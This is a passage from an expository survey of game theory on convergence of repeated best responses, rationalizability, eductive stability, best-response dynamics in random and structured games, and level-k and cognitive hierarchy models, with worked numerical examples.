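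Cournot's game has two such patterns. Differences between firms halve at every step, while an error in total output is multiplied by −(n − 1)/2. Four firms that start at 12, 20, 28 and 36 have the correct total of 96, so they move to 18, 22, 26 and 30, then to 21, 23, 25 and 27, and so on towards 24 each. If the last firm had started at 37, the total would have been off by 1, and that error would have changed sign and grown by half at every step, so the firms would have seemed to converge at first and then begun to oscillate.

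If the responses are curved, eigenvalues describe only what happens near the equilibrium. Suppose each step turns a distance d from equilibrium into −d³/100. Starting at 5, the distance becomes −1.25, then 0.02, and quickly approaches zero. Starting at 10, it alternates between −10 and 10 forever. Starting at 11, it becomes −13.3, then 23.6, and keeps growing in size. Guaranteeing convergence from every starting belief requires a stronger condition, such as a *contraction*, in which each step shrinks the distance between any two sets of expectations by at least a fixed proportion.

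### Removing what no rational player would do

The Cournot chain assumes that each firm expects its rivals to keep their quantities unchanged, which is an implausible belief for a sophisticated firm. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently asked what follows from rationality alone. Both arrived at rationalizability, a property that both stations had in the railway game. The rationalizable actions are those that survive repeated elimination. The first round removes every action that is not a best response to any belief about what rivals will do. Each later round removes the actions that were best responses only if a rival might choose something already removed, and the process ends when no more actions can be removed.

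With two firms, the steps are:

1. No belief justifies producing more than 60, which leaves 0 to 60.
2. A firm whose rival produces at most 60 should produce at least 30, which leaves 30 to 60.
3. A firm whose rival produces at least 30 should produce at most 45, which leaves 30 to 45.
4. A firm whose rival produces at most 45 should produce at least 37.5, which leaves 37.5 to 45.

Only an output of 40 survives every round. The new limits, 60, 30, 45 and 37.5, are the same as the outputs in the two-firm column above, although here no firm expects its rival to keep its output unchanged. Bernheim also proves that any action that survives enough rounds is close to a rationalizable one, but he doubts that people check their beliefs for that many rounds.

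With three or more firms, the removal stops after the first step, as Battigalli (2023) shows in *Rationalizability*. A firm can justify producing nothing by expecting two rivals to produce 60 each. Each rival could justify 60 by expecting everyone else to produce nothing, and so on. Bernheim concedes that such beliefs may be improbable, but they are consistent with rationality. Every output from 0 to 60 is therefore rationalizable, although the game has only one equilibrium.

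Bernheim proves that with two players, only the equilibrium is rationalizable if repeated best response reaches it from every starting point and each step near it reduces the distance to it. These conditions are not enough for three or more players, because a player can then believe that one rival expects high output while another expects low output, which gives more ways to justify an extreme action. Bernheim's sufficient condition for n players is that each step shrinks distances by a factor of more than √(n − 1). With three players, this means each step shrinks distances to less than 71% of their previous size.

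### Farmers who think before they plant

Economic models often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's forecasts are correct on average given what they know. John Muth defended the assumption in 1961 by arguing that people benefit from forecasting correctly. In *An Exploration of the Eductive Justifications of the Rational-Expectations Hypothesis*, Guesnerie (1992) objects that a correct forecast must allow for other people's forecasts, which may be wrong. An equilibrium is *eductively stable* if rational people can work it out by reasoning alone.

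In Guesnerie's main example, many small farmers decide how much to plant before they know the price. Buyers demand A − Bp at price p, and farmers who expect price p supply Cp. If demand is 120 − 2p and supply is p, the equilibrium price is 40. Nobody buys at a price above 60, so the farmers will not supply more than 60. The price therefore cannot fall below 30, so they will supply at least 30, and the price cannot rise above 45. These limits are the same as for the two firms because b is −C/B, which is −0.5 here. The equilibrium is eductively stable if C is smaller than B, that is, if supply reacts less strongly to price than demand does.

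If supply is 3p instead, the equilibrium price is 24 and b is −1.5. Farmers who expect a price of 60 would supply 180, which is more than buyers would take even at a price of zero, so farmers can't rule out any price from 0 to 60 by this reasoning.

This is the same process as in the cobweb model, a textbook model in which farmers plant according to last year's price, except that the steps happen in the farmers' reasoning instead of in the market. Guesnerie calls the steps "notional time". The farmers also need to know much more than in the textbook model. The supply and demand curves and everyone's rationality must be *common knowledge*, so that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Guesnerie acknowledges that this goes well beyond ordinary individual rationality.

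When the curves are not straight, the condition may hold only near the equilibrium. A government can then help by promising a minimum or maximum price, if everyone believes the promise and the limit is close enough to the equilibrium for the reasoning to converge. If supply and demand are certain, the promise costs nothing, because the price settles at the equilibrium and the government never has to intervene. If harvests are uncertain, the government sometimes has to intervene. Guesnerie also finds that coordination is easier when some suppliers can observe earlier decisions, which fits the result for firms that take turns.

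Eductive stability can fail in larger models. Evans, Guesnerie and McGough (2014), in *Eductive Stability in Real Business Cycle Models*, study a standard model of the whole economy in which people plan far ahead. People's plans in this model react so strongly to expectations that eductive stability never holds, even if everyone is perfectly rational and considers only small deviations from equilibrium.

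### Dominated strategies and Cournot stability

An action is *strongly dominated* if another action gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. A game is *dominance solvable* if repeatedly removing such actions leaves one action for each player. Moulin (1984), in *Dominance solvability and cournot stability*, showed that under certain conditions a dominance-solvable game is also *Cournot stable*, meaning that repeated simultaneous best response converges from every starting point. As Börgers and Janssen (1995) explain in *On the Dominance Solvability of Large Cournot Games*, each player must choose from a closed interval of numbers, and payoffs must be continuous and strictly quasi-concave, which here means that a player's payoff has a single peak as their own action varies.

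Because profit has a single peak, removing dominated actions is equivalent to removing actions that are never best responses. Suppose a firm's highest best response to anything its rivals might do is 60. Its profit falls as it moves from 60 to 70, whatever the rivals do, so 60 dominates 70. The same argument rules out actions below the lowest best response.

Börgers and Janssen prove the converse for their Cournot games, in which the firms are identical and produce less when they expect their rivals to produce more. If the removal leaves a whole interval of outputs, all the firms can cycle together between its lower and upper ends, so the game is not Cournot stable.

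Adding firms to a market with fixed demand moves the equilibrium price towards cost but doesn't make the outcome easier to predict, because entry makes b more negative and leaves every output up to the monopoly level rationalizable. Börgers and Janssen show that this can change if the number of buyers grows too. Apart from borderline cases, a large enough market is then dominance solvable exactly when the cobweb converges from every starting price.

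Guesnerie's farmers illustrate this if each one accounts for their own effect on the price. Suppose there are n farmers, demand is n times the original, and each farmer's costs would lead them to supply Cp at price p if they ignored that effect. The feedback slope becomes −(n − 1)/(2 + nB/C). With B = 2 and C = 1, the slope stays between 0 and −0.5 however many farmers there are. With B = 2 and C = 3, it reaches −1 at nine farmers and approaches −1.5 as the market grows. Eight farmers can therefore reason their way to the equilibrium, but ten cannot.

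*A fixed point characterization of the dominance-solvability of lattice games* (2007) gives a test for games with ordered actions. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts had already shown that, under strategic complements, such a game is dominance solvable exactly when it has one Nash equilibrium. Under strategic substitutes, there must be only one combination of actions that returns to itself after two best-response steps. Three Cournot firms fail this test because, if each starts with an output of 20, they all move to 40 and then back to 20. With complements and a slope above 1, a game can fail because it has extra equilibria at the limits of the range, like the one at 100 in the number-naming game.

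### When very high-order beliefs stop mattering

So far, the firms have all known the demand for their product. Suppose instead that the price is θ − Q and that neither of two firms knows θ. Each firm needs an expectation of θ (first order), an expectation of the other's expectation (second order), and so on. Weinstein and Yildiz (2006), in *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty*, show that a firm's equilibrium output is

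½ × (first-order expectation) − ¼ × (second-order) + ⅛ × (third-order) − …

If every expectation is 120, the running totals are 60, 30, 45, 37.5 and so on, and they converge to an output of 40. If the first two expectations are 120 but all the later ones are 100, output falls to 38.3. If only the expectations from the eleventh order onwards change to 100, output falls by less than 0.01.

Weinstein and Yildiz generalise this with a condition they call *global stability under uncertainty*. When a player's beliefs about the others' actions change, the player's best response must change by at most b times as much, for some fixed b below 1. Fixing the first k orders of belief then determines the equilibrium action to within b^k times the largest possible difference between equilibrium actions. If best responses are also unique, each player has only one rationalizable strategy.

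For actions that are numbers, they offer a test based on marginal payoff, the gain from raising one's own action slightly. The test uses a ratio for each rival, which is the largest effect that a change in the rival's action can have on a player's marginal payoff, divided by the smallest effect that a change in the player's own action can have on it. If these ratios add up to less than 1 for every player, the condition holds, provided that payoffs are smooth and strictly concave in a player's own action and each player chooses from an interval. In Cournot's game with n firms, the ratios add up to (n − 1)/2, so the game passes the test only when there are two firms.

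When b is above 1, the predicted action can be finite but very sensitive to small errors in high-order expectations. In another of their examples, two players want to match an unknown quantity plus b times the other's action, and each sees a noisy signal of the quantity. If b is 1.5, the signal is 1 and the noise halves the expectation at each order, the successive orders contribute 0.5, 0.375, 0.28 and so on, which add up to an action of 2. But the tenth-order expectation has a weight of 1.5⁹, or about 38, so an error of only 0.1 in that expectation changes the predicted action by about 3.8.

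An earlier paper by Weinstein and Yildiz, *Finite-Order Implications of Any Equilibrium*, contains a counterpart to the stability result. If the players might be uncertain about a rich enough range of possibilities, changing only their high-order beliefs can produce every outcome that survives the repeated removal of actions that are never the single best response. For three Cournot firms, this means an observer can't rule out any output from 0 to 60, however many lower orders of belief the observer knows. Penta (2012), in *Higher Order Uncertainty and Information*, objects that results of this kind assume players have no information about payoffs. That assumption is often unrealistic, since a firm usually knows at least its own costs.

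## What happens when each player has only a few actions?

A firm can change its output by a tiny amount, but Holmes can only get out at Dover or Canterbury. When each player has only a few actions, best responses jump from one action to another and cannot approach an equilibrium gradually. But we can draw every path the reasoning might take.

The drawing has a dot for every combination of actions. A game with two players and two actions each has four dots, and one with three players and ten actions each has 1,000. If the players revise simultaneously, an arrow leads from each dot to the combination they reach when each chooses a best response to it. A *pure equilibrium*, meaning a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises, is a dot whose arrow leads back to itself.

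Suppose players always break ties between best responses in the same way. Each dot then has exactly one outgoing arrow. Because there are finitely many dots, a path must eventually return to a dot it has already passed, and from then on it repeats. Every path therefore ends at a fixed point or in a cycle.

### Three games with two actions

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, the police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each spends one year in prison, and if both confess, each spends five. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other gets ten years. Confessing saves a year if the other suspect stays silent and five years if the other confesses, so it is a *dominant* action, one that is best whatever the other player does. All four arrows lead to the dot where both confess, and the reasoning ends after one step.

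In the next two games, each player shows heads (H) or tails (T). In matching pennies, the first player wants the coins to match and the second wants them to differ. In the matching game, both want them to match. The table shows where each combination leads when both players revise simultaneously, with the first player's coin listed first.

| From | Matching pennies | Matching game |
|---|---|---|
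| H, H | H, T | H, H |
| H, T | T, T | T, H |
| T, T | T, H | T, T |
| T, H | H, H | H, T |

In matching pennies, play cycles through all four combinations of actions, and there is no pure equilibrium. The railway game has the same cycle, with Moriarty as the player who wants to match. Only one player wants to change at each combination, so the cycle is the same when the players take turns.

The matching game has two pure equilibria, but players who start at H, T and revise simultaneously swap choices forever, like the two people in the corridor. If they take turns, they match after the first revision, and the side they match on depends on who goes first.

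When players take turns, their moves can be drawn as what game theorists call a *best-response graph*. It has the same dots as before, but each arrow shows a single player switching to a best response while the others stay put. Biggar and Shames (2025), in *Preference graphs*, show that two-player games with two actions each and no ties have only four such graphs, apart from relabelling. Three of them are the graphs of the games above. In the fourth, only one player has a dominant action. That player chooses it and the other responds, so play settles after at most two steps even if both players revise at the same time.

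### Potential games

A *potential game* has a single function, the potential, that changes by the same amount as any player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action. *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* (Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini, 2022) gives the usual short proof that play settles in such a game when players take turns revising their actions. Each revision that changes an action raises the player's payoff, and so raises the potential. There are finitely many combinations of actions, so the potential cannot rise forever. When it stops rising, no player can gain by revising alone, so the players have reached an equilibrium.

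The matching game has a potential of 1 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. The prisoner's dilemma has a potential of 0 if both suspects stay silent, 1 if one confesses and 6 if both do. This potential is highest when both confess, which is worse for both than silence, so a potential need not measure anyone's welfare. The expression in Cournot's market with a single peak at the equilibrium was also a potential.

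Matching pennies cannot have a potential, because the function would have to rise at each of the four revisions and still return to its starting value. More generally, Biggar and Shames explain that a function that rises with every improving revision exists exactly when no chain of such revisions leads back to its start. If there is no such chain, the function can give each combination of actions a value of minus the length of the longest chain of improving revisions that begins there.

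Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* that the guarantee holds for any order, fixed or random, in which players revise one at a time. The only requirement is that players who could gain eventually get a turn.

It does not hold for simultaneous revision, as the matching game shows. With two players, simultaneous revision amounts to two separate chains of turn-taking, as it did for the agents who adjusted their priors. In a potential game, each chain ends at an equilibrium. If both chains end at the same one, the players settle there. If one ends at (a, b′) and the other at (a′, b), the players alternate forever between (a, b) and (a′, b′). *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) uses this splitting to prove that,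 without ties, cycles cannot be longer than two steps.

### Supermodular games

In a *supermodular* game, each player's actions are ordered from low to high, and the gain from choosing a higher action never shrinks when the others raise theirs. A player's best response therefore rises or stays the same when the others choose higher actions, as with the strategic complements of the previous section. Joining a messaging service is an example, because it becomes more attractive as more of one's contacts join.

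Suppose everyone starts at the lowest action. The first step can only raise actions, and higher actions can only raise the next best responses, so the players climb until they stop at an equilibrium. They cannot climb past any equilibrium. While they are below it, their best responses are no higher than their best responses to the equilibrium actions, which are those same actions. They therefore stop at the lowest equilibrium. If everyone starts at the highest action, they descend to the highest equilibrium.

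*Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024) attributes this result to 1990 papers by Xavier Vives and by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019) describes the lowest and highest equilibria as the least and greatest fixed points of the joint best-response step.

The climb and the descent both reach an equilibrium whether players revise simultaneously or take turns in any order that gives everyone a chance to revise. If players start from other positions and revise simultaneously, their actions stay between the climbing and descending paths. The actions must therefore settle if the game has only one equilibrium, but they can cycle in the gap between two equilibria, as in the matching game.

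A similar result in *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* covers two players whose actions are strategic substitutes. They reach an extreme equilibrium if one starts at the highest action and the other at the lowest. Reversing the order of one player's actions turns substitutes into complements. This doesn't work for three players, because the other two remain substitutes for each other.

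Turn-taking can also cycle in a supermodular game. Suppose Ann wants to use the same messaging service as Cem, Ben wants to use the same one as Ann, and Cem wants to use the same one as Ben. They revise their choices in the order Ben, Ann, Cem.

| Who revises | Ann | Ben | Cem |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | new | old | old |
| Ben | new | new | old |
| Ann | old | new | old |
| Cem | old | new | new |
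| Ben | old | old | new |
| Ann | new | old | new |
| Cem | new | old | old |

After six turns they are back at the start. If Ann had gone first, she would have returned to the old service, and everyone would have agreed. In each row two people want to switch, but only one of those switches would end the cycle. If they drew lots for each turn, every switch would have a 50% chance of ending the cycle, so the chance of it lasting through ten switches would be about 0.1%.

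Neary (2026), in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, describes a way to reach an equilibrium from any starting position. Players first revise only upward until nobody wants to move up, then only downward. Moving down can't make anyone want to move up again, so the process ends at an equilibrium. If players revise in a random order, they will eventually follow such a route by chance.

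Going up and then down leads to the highest equilibrium that single revisions can reach from that position, and going down and then up leads to the lowest. Neary proves that the range between them can narrow but never widen as players revise in any order, even if their actions cycle forever. In one of Neary's examples, six people adopt an action if more than 60% of their neighbours have. Person 2 is linked to 3, 4 and 6, person 4 is also linked to 5, and person 6 to 1. If everyone except 1 and 3 has adopted the action, it could still spread to everyone or die out. Once person 3 adopts it, it can no longer die out, because persons 2 to 5 can sustain it among themselves.

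### How common are cycles?

Potential and supermodular games have special payoffs. Researchers study games in general by drawing the payoffs at random. In the basic model, every payoff is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties. The payoffs stay fixed while the players revise their actions. Whatever the others do, each of a player's actions is equally likely to be the best response.

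With two players and two actions each, one can simply count the possibilities.

| Type of game | Share | Taking turns | Simultaneous revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have a dominant action | 1/4 | settles | settles |
| One has a dominant action | 1/2 | settles | settles |
| Like the matching game | 1/8 | settles | swaps from half of the starts |
| Like matching pennies | 1/8 | cycles | cycles |

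Turn-taking thus reaches an equilibrium in 88% of these games. Heinrich and colleagues' exact formula gives 48% when each player has ten actions and 17% when each has a hundred. When each player has a large number of actions m, the probability is approximately √(π/m), which tends to zero as m grows.

The reason resembles the birthday problem. Suppose each player has 100 actions. Whenever a player faces an action for the first time, the best response is equally likely to be any of the 100. It has a 1% chance of being the action the player is already using, which would make the combination an equilibrium. The chance that it is some action from an earlier turn grows with the number of earlier actions, and the first such repeat closes a cycle.

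*Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) counts these cycles for two players who take turns. It uses a smaller graph, with a dot for each single action and an arrow to the other player's best response. A pure equilibrium is the shortest possible cycle, two actions that are best responses to each other. With n actions per player, the expected number of cycles, including equilibria, grows like half the natural logarithm of n, which is only two or three cycles for a hundred actions each and about seven for a million.

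The number of cycles that use ℓ actions of each player approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1/ℓ. The chance that at least one exists is therefore about 63% for a pure equilibrium, which uses one action each, 39% for a cycle with two actions each and 28% for one with three. The longest cycle's length is typically proportional to √n. A long cycle is less likely to exist than a short one, but more starting positions lead to it when it does. These effects cancel out, and Heinrich and colleagues find that players are about as likely to end at an equilibrium as in a cycle of any particular short length.

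### Shared and opposed interests

The results change if the players' payoffs are related. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, Karelas and colleagues find about as many of the longer cycles as in games with independent payoffs when each player has many actions. But pure equilibria become very rare, and with ten actions each, only about one random zero-sum game in 9,000 has one.

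If both players always receive the same payoff, turn-taking no longer leads to cycles, and there are about n/2 pure equilibria. The players also find one quickly. After the first revision, the current payoff is the highest of about n payoffs. The other player compares it with about n new ones, so there is a 1/2 chance that neither player wants to move. Otherwise, the chance of stopping after the next revision is 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. Mimun and colleagues calculate an average of e − 1, or about 1.7, revisions.

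They also study games between these extremes, in which the second player's payoff for each combination of actions equals the first player's with probability p and is otherwise independent. As the number of actions grows, the probability that turn-taking reaches an equilibrium tends to 1 if p is any fixed number above zero, but to 0 if p is zero. With a hundred actions each and p = 0.1, the expected number of pure equilibria is about six.

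A slight similarity of interests is not always enough to prevent cycles. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, instead draw pairs of payoffs from a normal distribution with a given correlation. In their simulations, cycles come to predominate as the number of actions grows, unless the correlation is large and positive. A likely explanation is that in the model of Mimun and colleagues, one player's best outcome is sometimes worth exactly as much to the other. With correlated normal payoffs, that outcome is usually good for the other player too, but when there are many alternatives, one of them is often better. With a correlation of −0.7 and ten actions each, Pangallo and colleagues find that only 2.7% of games have equilibria but no cycles.

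Two players with identical payoffs and many actions usually fail to reach an equilibrium if they revise simultaneously instead of taking turns. Their path splits into two chains of turn-taking. With a hundred actions each, there are about fifty equilibria, so the chains usually end at different ones, and each player keeps swapping between two actions. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that the probability of swapping forever tends to 1 as the number of actions grows, and that with enough actions the swapping starts within ten steps in at least 95% of games. But in their simulations with three or four players, simultaneous revision nearly always reached an equilibrium. With three players, each response depends on the last actions of two others, so the path no longer splits into chains.

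### Fixed and random turns

With three or more players and independent payoffs, the order of turns greatly affects whether play reaches an equilibrium. Heinrich and colleagues prove that if players revise their actions in a fixed rotation, the probability of reaching an equilibrium tends to zero as the number of players or actions grows. This probability depends mainly on how many combinations of the others' actions each player can face. That number is 100 both for three players with ten actions each and for two players with a hundred actions each, so both groups should reach an equilibrium in about 17% of games.

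If a random draw decides who revises next, play reaches a pure equilibrium in close to 63% of large random games, which is also the share that have one. Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues (2019) prove in *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* that when each player has two actions and ties are possible but rare, the probability of reaching an equilibrium tends to 1 as the number of players grows. Without ties, the same holds among games that have a pure equilibrium. Heinrich and colleagues find the same pattern in simulations with more actions per player.

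The example of Ann, Ben and Cem shows why. In a fixed rotation, the current actions and the next player determine everything that follows, so the players enter a permanent cycle once the same actions recur with the same player next. Under a random order, several players may want to move at the same combination of actions, and eventually one of them makes the move that leads out of the cycle. With two players, a random order only slows the process down, because the player who has just revised is content and only the other can want to move.

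This escape is possible only if play can reach a pure equilibrium. In *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) call a game *connected* if it has a pure equilibrium and players switching to best responses one at a time can get from any non-equilibrium combination of actions to every pure equilibrium. Among random games that have a pure equilibrium, the share that are connected tends to zero for two players as the number of actions grows, but to about 98.7% for three players and 99.998% for four.

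Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no simple rule based only on a player's own payoffs and the last round's actions can reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. Johnston and colleagues show that the games where such a rule fails can be rare. Their rule is best response with inertia, in which players sometimes repeat their last action instead of revising it. It reaches an equilibrium in every connected game without anyone having to organise the turns.

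### Are real games like random ones?

Pangallo and colleagues compare their approach with that of the ecologist Robert May, who showed in the 1970s that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, so ecologists had to ask what makes them unusual. Similarly, equilibrium is a poor prediction for auctions, elections and price competition if they resemble random games with many actions and opposed interests, and if they don't, researchers need to explain why.

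Cycles also matter for players who follow less mechanical rules. Pangallo and colleagues simulated six learning rules, several of which have some support from experiments with people, in 1,000 random games with 20 actions per player. The share of cycles among a game's possible end points accounted for more than 75% of the variation in how often each rule failed to converge. But the learners did not follow the cycles closely, and their behaviour was often chaotic.

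Real games may not behave like random ones, mainly because their payoffs have a pattern. A shop earns almost the same at a price of 10.00 as at 10.01, but in a random game the payoffs of neighbouring actions are unrelated. Random games can therefore be a misleading guide to Cournot's market with four firms, even if the firms can only choose whole-number outputs. The market's payoffs have a potential, so play settles when the firms take turns revising in a fixed rotation, whereas in large random games it usually doesn't. When all players revise at once, play nearly always settles in random potential games with four players, but Cournot's four firms swing between zero and the monopoly output forever.

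## What do level-k and cognitive hierarchy models predict at higher levels?

In the chains described so far, all the players take the same number of reasoning steps. But one person may stop after one step and another after three, and each may have an opinion about where the other stops. Level models give each player a *level*, the number of steps they take from the starting belief.

Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson (1994, 1995) and Rosemarie Nagel (1995) introduced the first such model, now called *level-k*. Level 0 is the starting belief, usually that people choose at random. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. A *level-k player* is certain that every opponent is at level k − 1. Some versions relax this slightly. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) points out that in Stahl and Wilson's 1994 model, higher-level players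 allow for mistakes by lower-level ones.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, replaced the certainty with a mixture. In a *cognitive hierarchy*, a level-k player best responds to a population made up of all the levels from 0 to k − 1. The actual share of each level follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

where τ (tau) is the average level. This distribution follows from assuming that the ratio of level-k players to level-(k − 1) players shrinks in proportion to 1/k, because every further step puts more strain on working memory.

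In the cognitive hierarchy model, players know the relative shares of the levels below them but believe that nobody else has reached their own level, so they rescale the lower levels' shares to add up to 100%. If τ is 1.5, the value that Camerer and colleagues suggest for predicting behaviour in new games, 22% of players are at level 0 and 33% at level 1. A level-2 player therefore believes that 40% of opponents are at level 0 and 60% at level 1.

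### Guessing two thirds of the average

In the guessing game described earlier, suppose that level 0 guesses 50 on average and that the group is large enough for players to ignore their own effect on the average. The table uses τ = 1.5 for the cognitive hierarchy model.

| Level | Level-k guess | Share of population in hierarchy | Average expected in hierarchy | Guess in hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
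| 0 | 50 | 22.3% | – | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.5% | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 25.1% | 40 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 12.6% | 35.9 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 4.7% | 34.3 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 1.4% | 33.7 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | below 0.01% | 33.5 | 22.3 |

Level-k guesses are 50 × (2/3)^k, so they tend to 0, the equilibrium. In the hierarchy they stop falling at about 22.3.

The models' predictions differ because of how much each new level changes the next player's expectation. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a level-3 player expects an average of 35.9 and guesses a third less. A level-4 player believes that only 13% of opponents are at level 3, so the expected average falls by a third of 13%, or about 4.5%. For levels 1 to 5, each level's share of the players at or below it is 60%, 31%, 13%, 5% and 1%. These shares shrink so fast that their sum is finite, so the expected average has a positive limit. In the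 level-k model, players expect all their opponents to be exactly one level below them, so the expected average falls by a full third at each level.

The limit of 22.3 is two thirds of 33.5, the actual average guess in this population, so a very high-level player in the cognitive hierarchy model would win. In a population of level-k players with the same shares at each level, the average guess would be 30.3 and the target 20.2. Level-2 players would come closest to the target, and a level-10 player's guess of 0.9 would be one of the worst.

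With only two players, every player above level 0 guesses 0 in both models, because the lower of two guesses is always closer to two thirds of their average.

### Matching pennies

The feedback slope in the guessing game is 2/3, so even repeated best responses converge. Matching pennies has no such slope, and its players in the previous section cycled through all four combinations of heads and tails. Suppose that level 0 plays heads 60% of the time in both roles.

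| Level | Level-k: matcher, mismatcher | Hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | Hierarchy, τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H, T | H, T | H, T |
| 2 | T, T | T, T | T, T |
| 3 | T, H | T, T | T, H |
| 4 | H, H | T, T | T, H |
| 5 | H, T | T, H | H, H |
| 6 | T, T | T, H | H, H |
| 7 | T, H | T, H | H, H |
| 8 | H, H | T, H | H, H |

The level-k column repeats every four levels. In the hierarchy with τ = 1.5, the matcher plays tails from level 2 onwards. The mismatcher changes later. At level 4, the mismatcher still expects 50.1% of matchers to play heads and so plays tails. At level 5, the expected share falls to 47.7%, and the mismatcher plays heads from then on.

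The cycle ends in the cognitive hierarchy model because players' beliefs stop changing. A level-20 player and a level-21 player hold almost the same beliefs about the population, since hardly anybody is at level 20. Camerer and colleagues call this "increasingly rational expectations", because the beliefs approach the true shares as the level rises. In level-k models, beliefs become less realistic as the level rises, since a level-10 player is certain that everyone else is at level 9.

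But the population that the high levels respond to need not be in equilibrium. With τ = 1.5, matchers play heads 47% of the time and mismatchers 15%, whereas in equilibrium both would play heads half the time. A high-level matcher who plays tails wins 85% of the time against this population. Against a high-level mismatcher, who plays heads, that matcher would always lose and would have done better to play heads. With τ = 3, high-level players in both roles play heads, so the matcher would always win. The average level therefore determines both how long the cycle lasts and where it stops.

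### When the hierarchy does reach equilibrium

Once a level in the hierarchy chooses a pure equilibrium action, all higher levels do the same. Camerer and colleagues prove this for the case where everyone at that level chooses the action. In their proof, the next level faces the mixture of lower levels that the previous level faced, plus players who choose the equilibrium action. The action is a best response to that mixture and also to itself, so it's a best response to the two combined.

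Raising τ doesn't always bring the hierarchy to equilibrium. If τ is very large, a player at a fairly low level believes that almost all opponents are one level below, as in the level-k model. This leads to the equilibrium in games where removing weakly dominated actions reaches it in a finite number of rounds. An action is *weakly dominated* if another is never worse and sometimes better. In matching pennies, a larger τ only makes the cycle continue through more levels.

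The cognitive hierarchy model can also predict behavior close to equilibrium even though players at no level are trying to reach it. Suppose that many firms decide at once whether to enter a market with room for 30% of them. A firm that enters earns 1 if there is enough room and 0 if there is not, and a firm that stays out earns 0.5. Half of the level-0 firms enter. In the level-k model, firms at odd levels stay out and firms at even levels above 0 enter. In the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5, level-1 firms stay out, and level-2 firms enter because they expect only 20% of the others to do so. Level-3 firms expect 45% to enter, so they stay out, as do firms at all higher levels. In total, about 36% of firms enter, compared with 30% in equilibrium.

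Camerer and colleagues call the hierarchy "pseudo-sequential" because higher levels behave as if they had watched lower levels move first. The hierarchy therefore has some of the steadying effect of alternating revision, even though everyone chooses at the same time. Too many firms still enter when the market has little room, because half of the level-0 firms enter regardless of demand.

*Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) explains that in two-player games, a level-k player's action always survives k rounds of removing strictly dominated actions, but a cognitive hierarchy player's action might not, because that player responds to a mix of lower levels. The guessing game with many players shows the same difference. Each round of removal cuts the highest remaining guess by a third, from 100 to 66.7, 44.4, 29.6 and then 19.8. At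 level 4, the level-k guess of 9.9 is well below this last limit, while the cognitive hierarchy guess of 22.8 is above it. The higher guess isn't a mistake, since the level-0 players in the hierarchy really do raise the average.

### Between the two hierarchies

Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026), in *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning*, connect the two models with a single parameter p. Their motivating examples are leaderboards and recommendation feeds, which may mostly show people others like themselves. A level-k player gives each lower level h a weight proportional to

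p^(k − h) × f(h)

and then normalises. With p = 1 this is the cognitive hierarchy. As p approaches 0, all the weight moves to level k − 1, and the model becomes level-k.

If the levels follow a Poisson distribution, reducing p has the same effect on beliefs as raising the average level from τ to τ/p. The guesses in the guessing game therefore have a positive limit for every p above 0 and tend to 0 only at the level-k extreme. Other distributions can give different results. If each level is half as common as the one below it, for example, the guesses tend to 0 whenever p is 0.5 or less. At exactly 0.5, the effect of p cancels the halving, so the player gives every lower level the same weight, which is just enough for the guesses to keep falling toward 0.

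Changing p changes what players believe about the population but not the population, so high-level players can do worse than moderate ones. In one example with τ = 2 and p = 0.3, the average guess is 27.3 and the target is 18.2. Level 3 guesses 17.8 and wins, while level 6 guesses 10.1. Ebrahimi and colleagues, who give this example, prove that under a Poisson distribution the highest levels win at p = 1, but that for any smaller p some finite level does better.

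The same happens in matching pennies. If τ is 1.5 and p is 0.5, players make the choices shown in the τ = 3 column of the table, since 1.5/0.5 = 3. Matchers at level 5 and above play heads, but only about a third of the actual mismatchers do, so matchers at levels 2 to 4, who play tails, win twice as often.

### Opponents at one's own level

In all these models, players believe that everyone else has reasoned less than they have. This is an odd assumption about sophisticated players, who might well wonder whether an opponent has reasoned as far as they have.

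Levin and Zhang (2022), in *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium*, propose a model called NLK, in which a player believes that an opponent is one level lower with probability λ and at the same level with probability 1 − λ. The model reduces to level-k when λ is 1 and to Nash equilibrium when λ is 0. Players at the same level must best respond to a mix of each other's play and the play of the level below, so finding each level's strategies requires solving for a fixed point. Levin and Zhang prove that one exists in every finite game.

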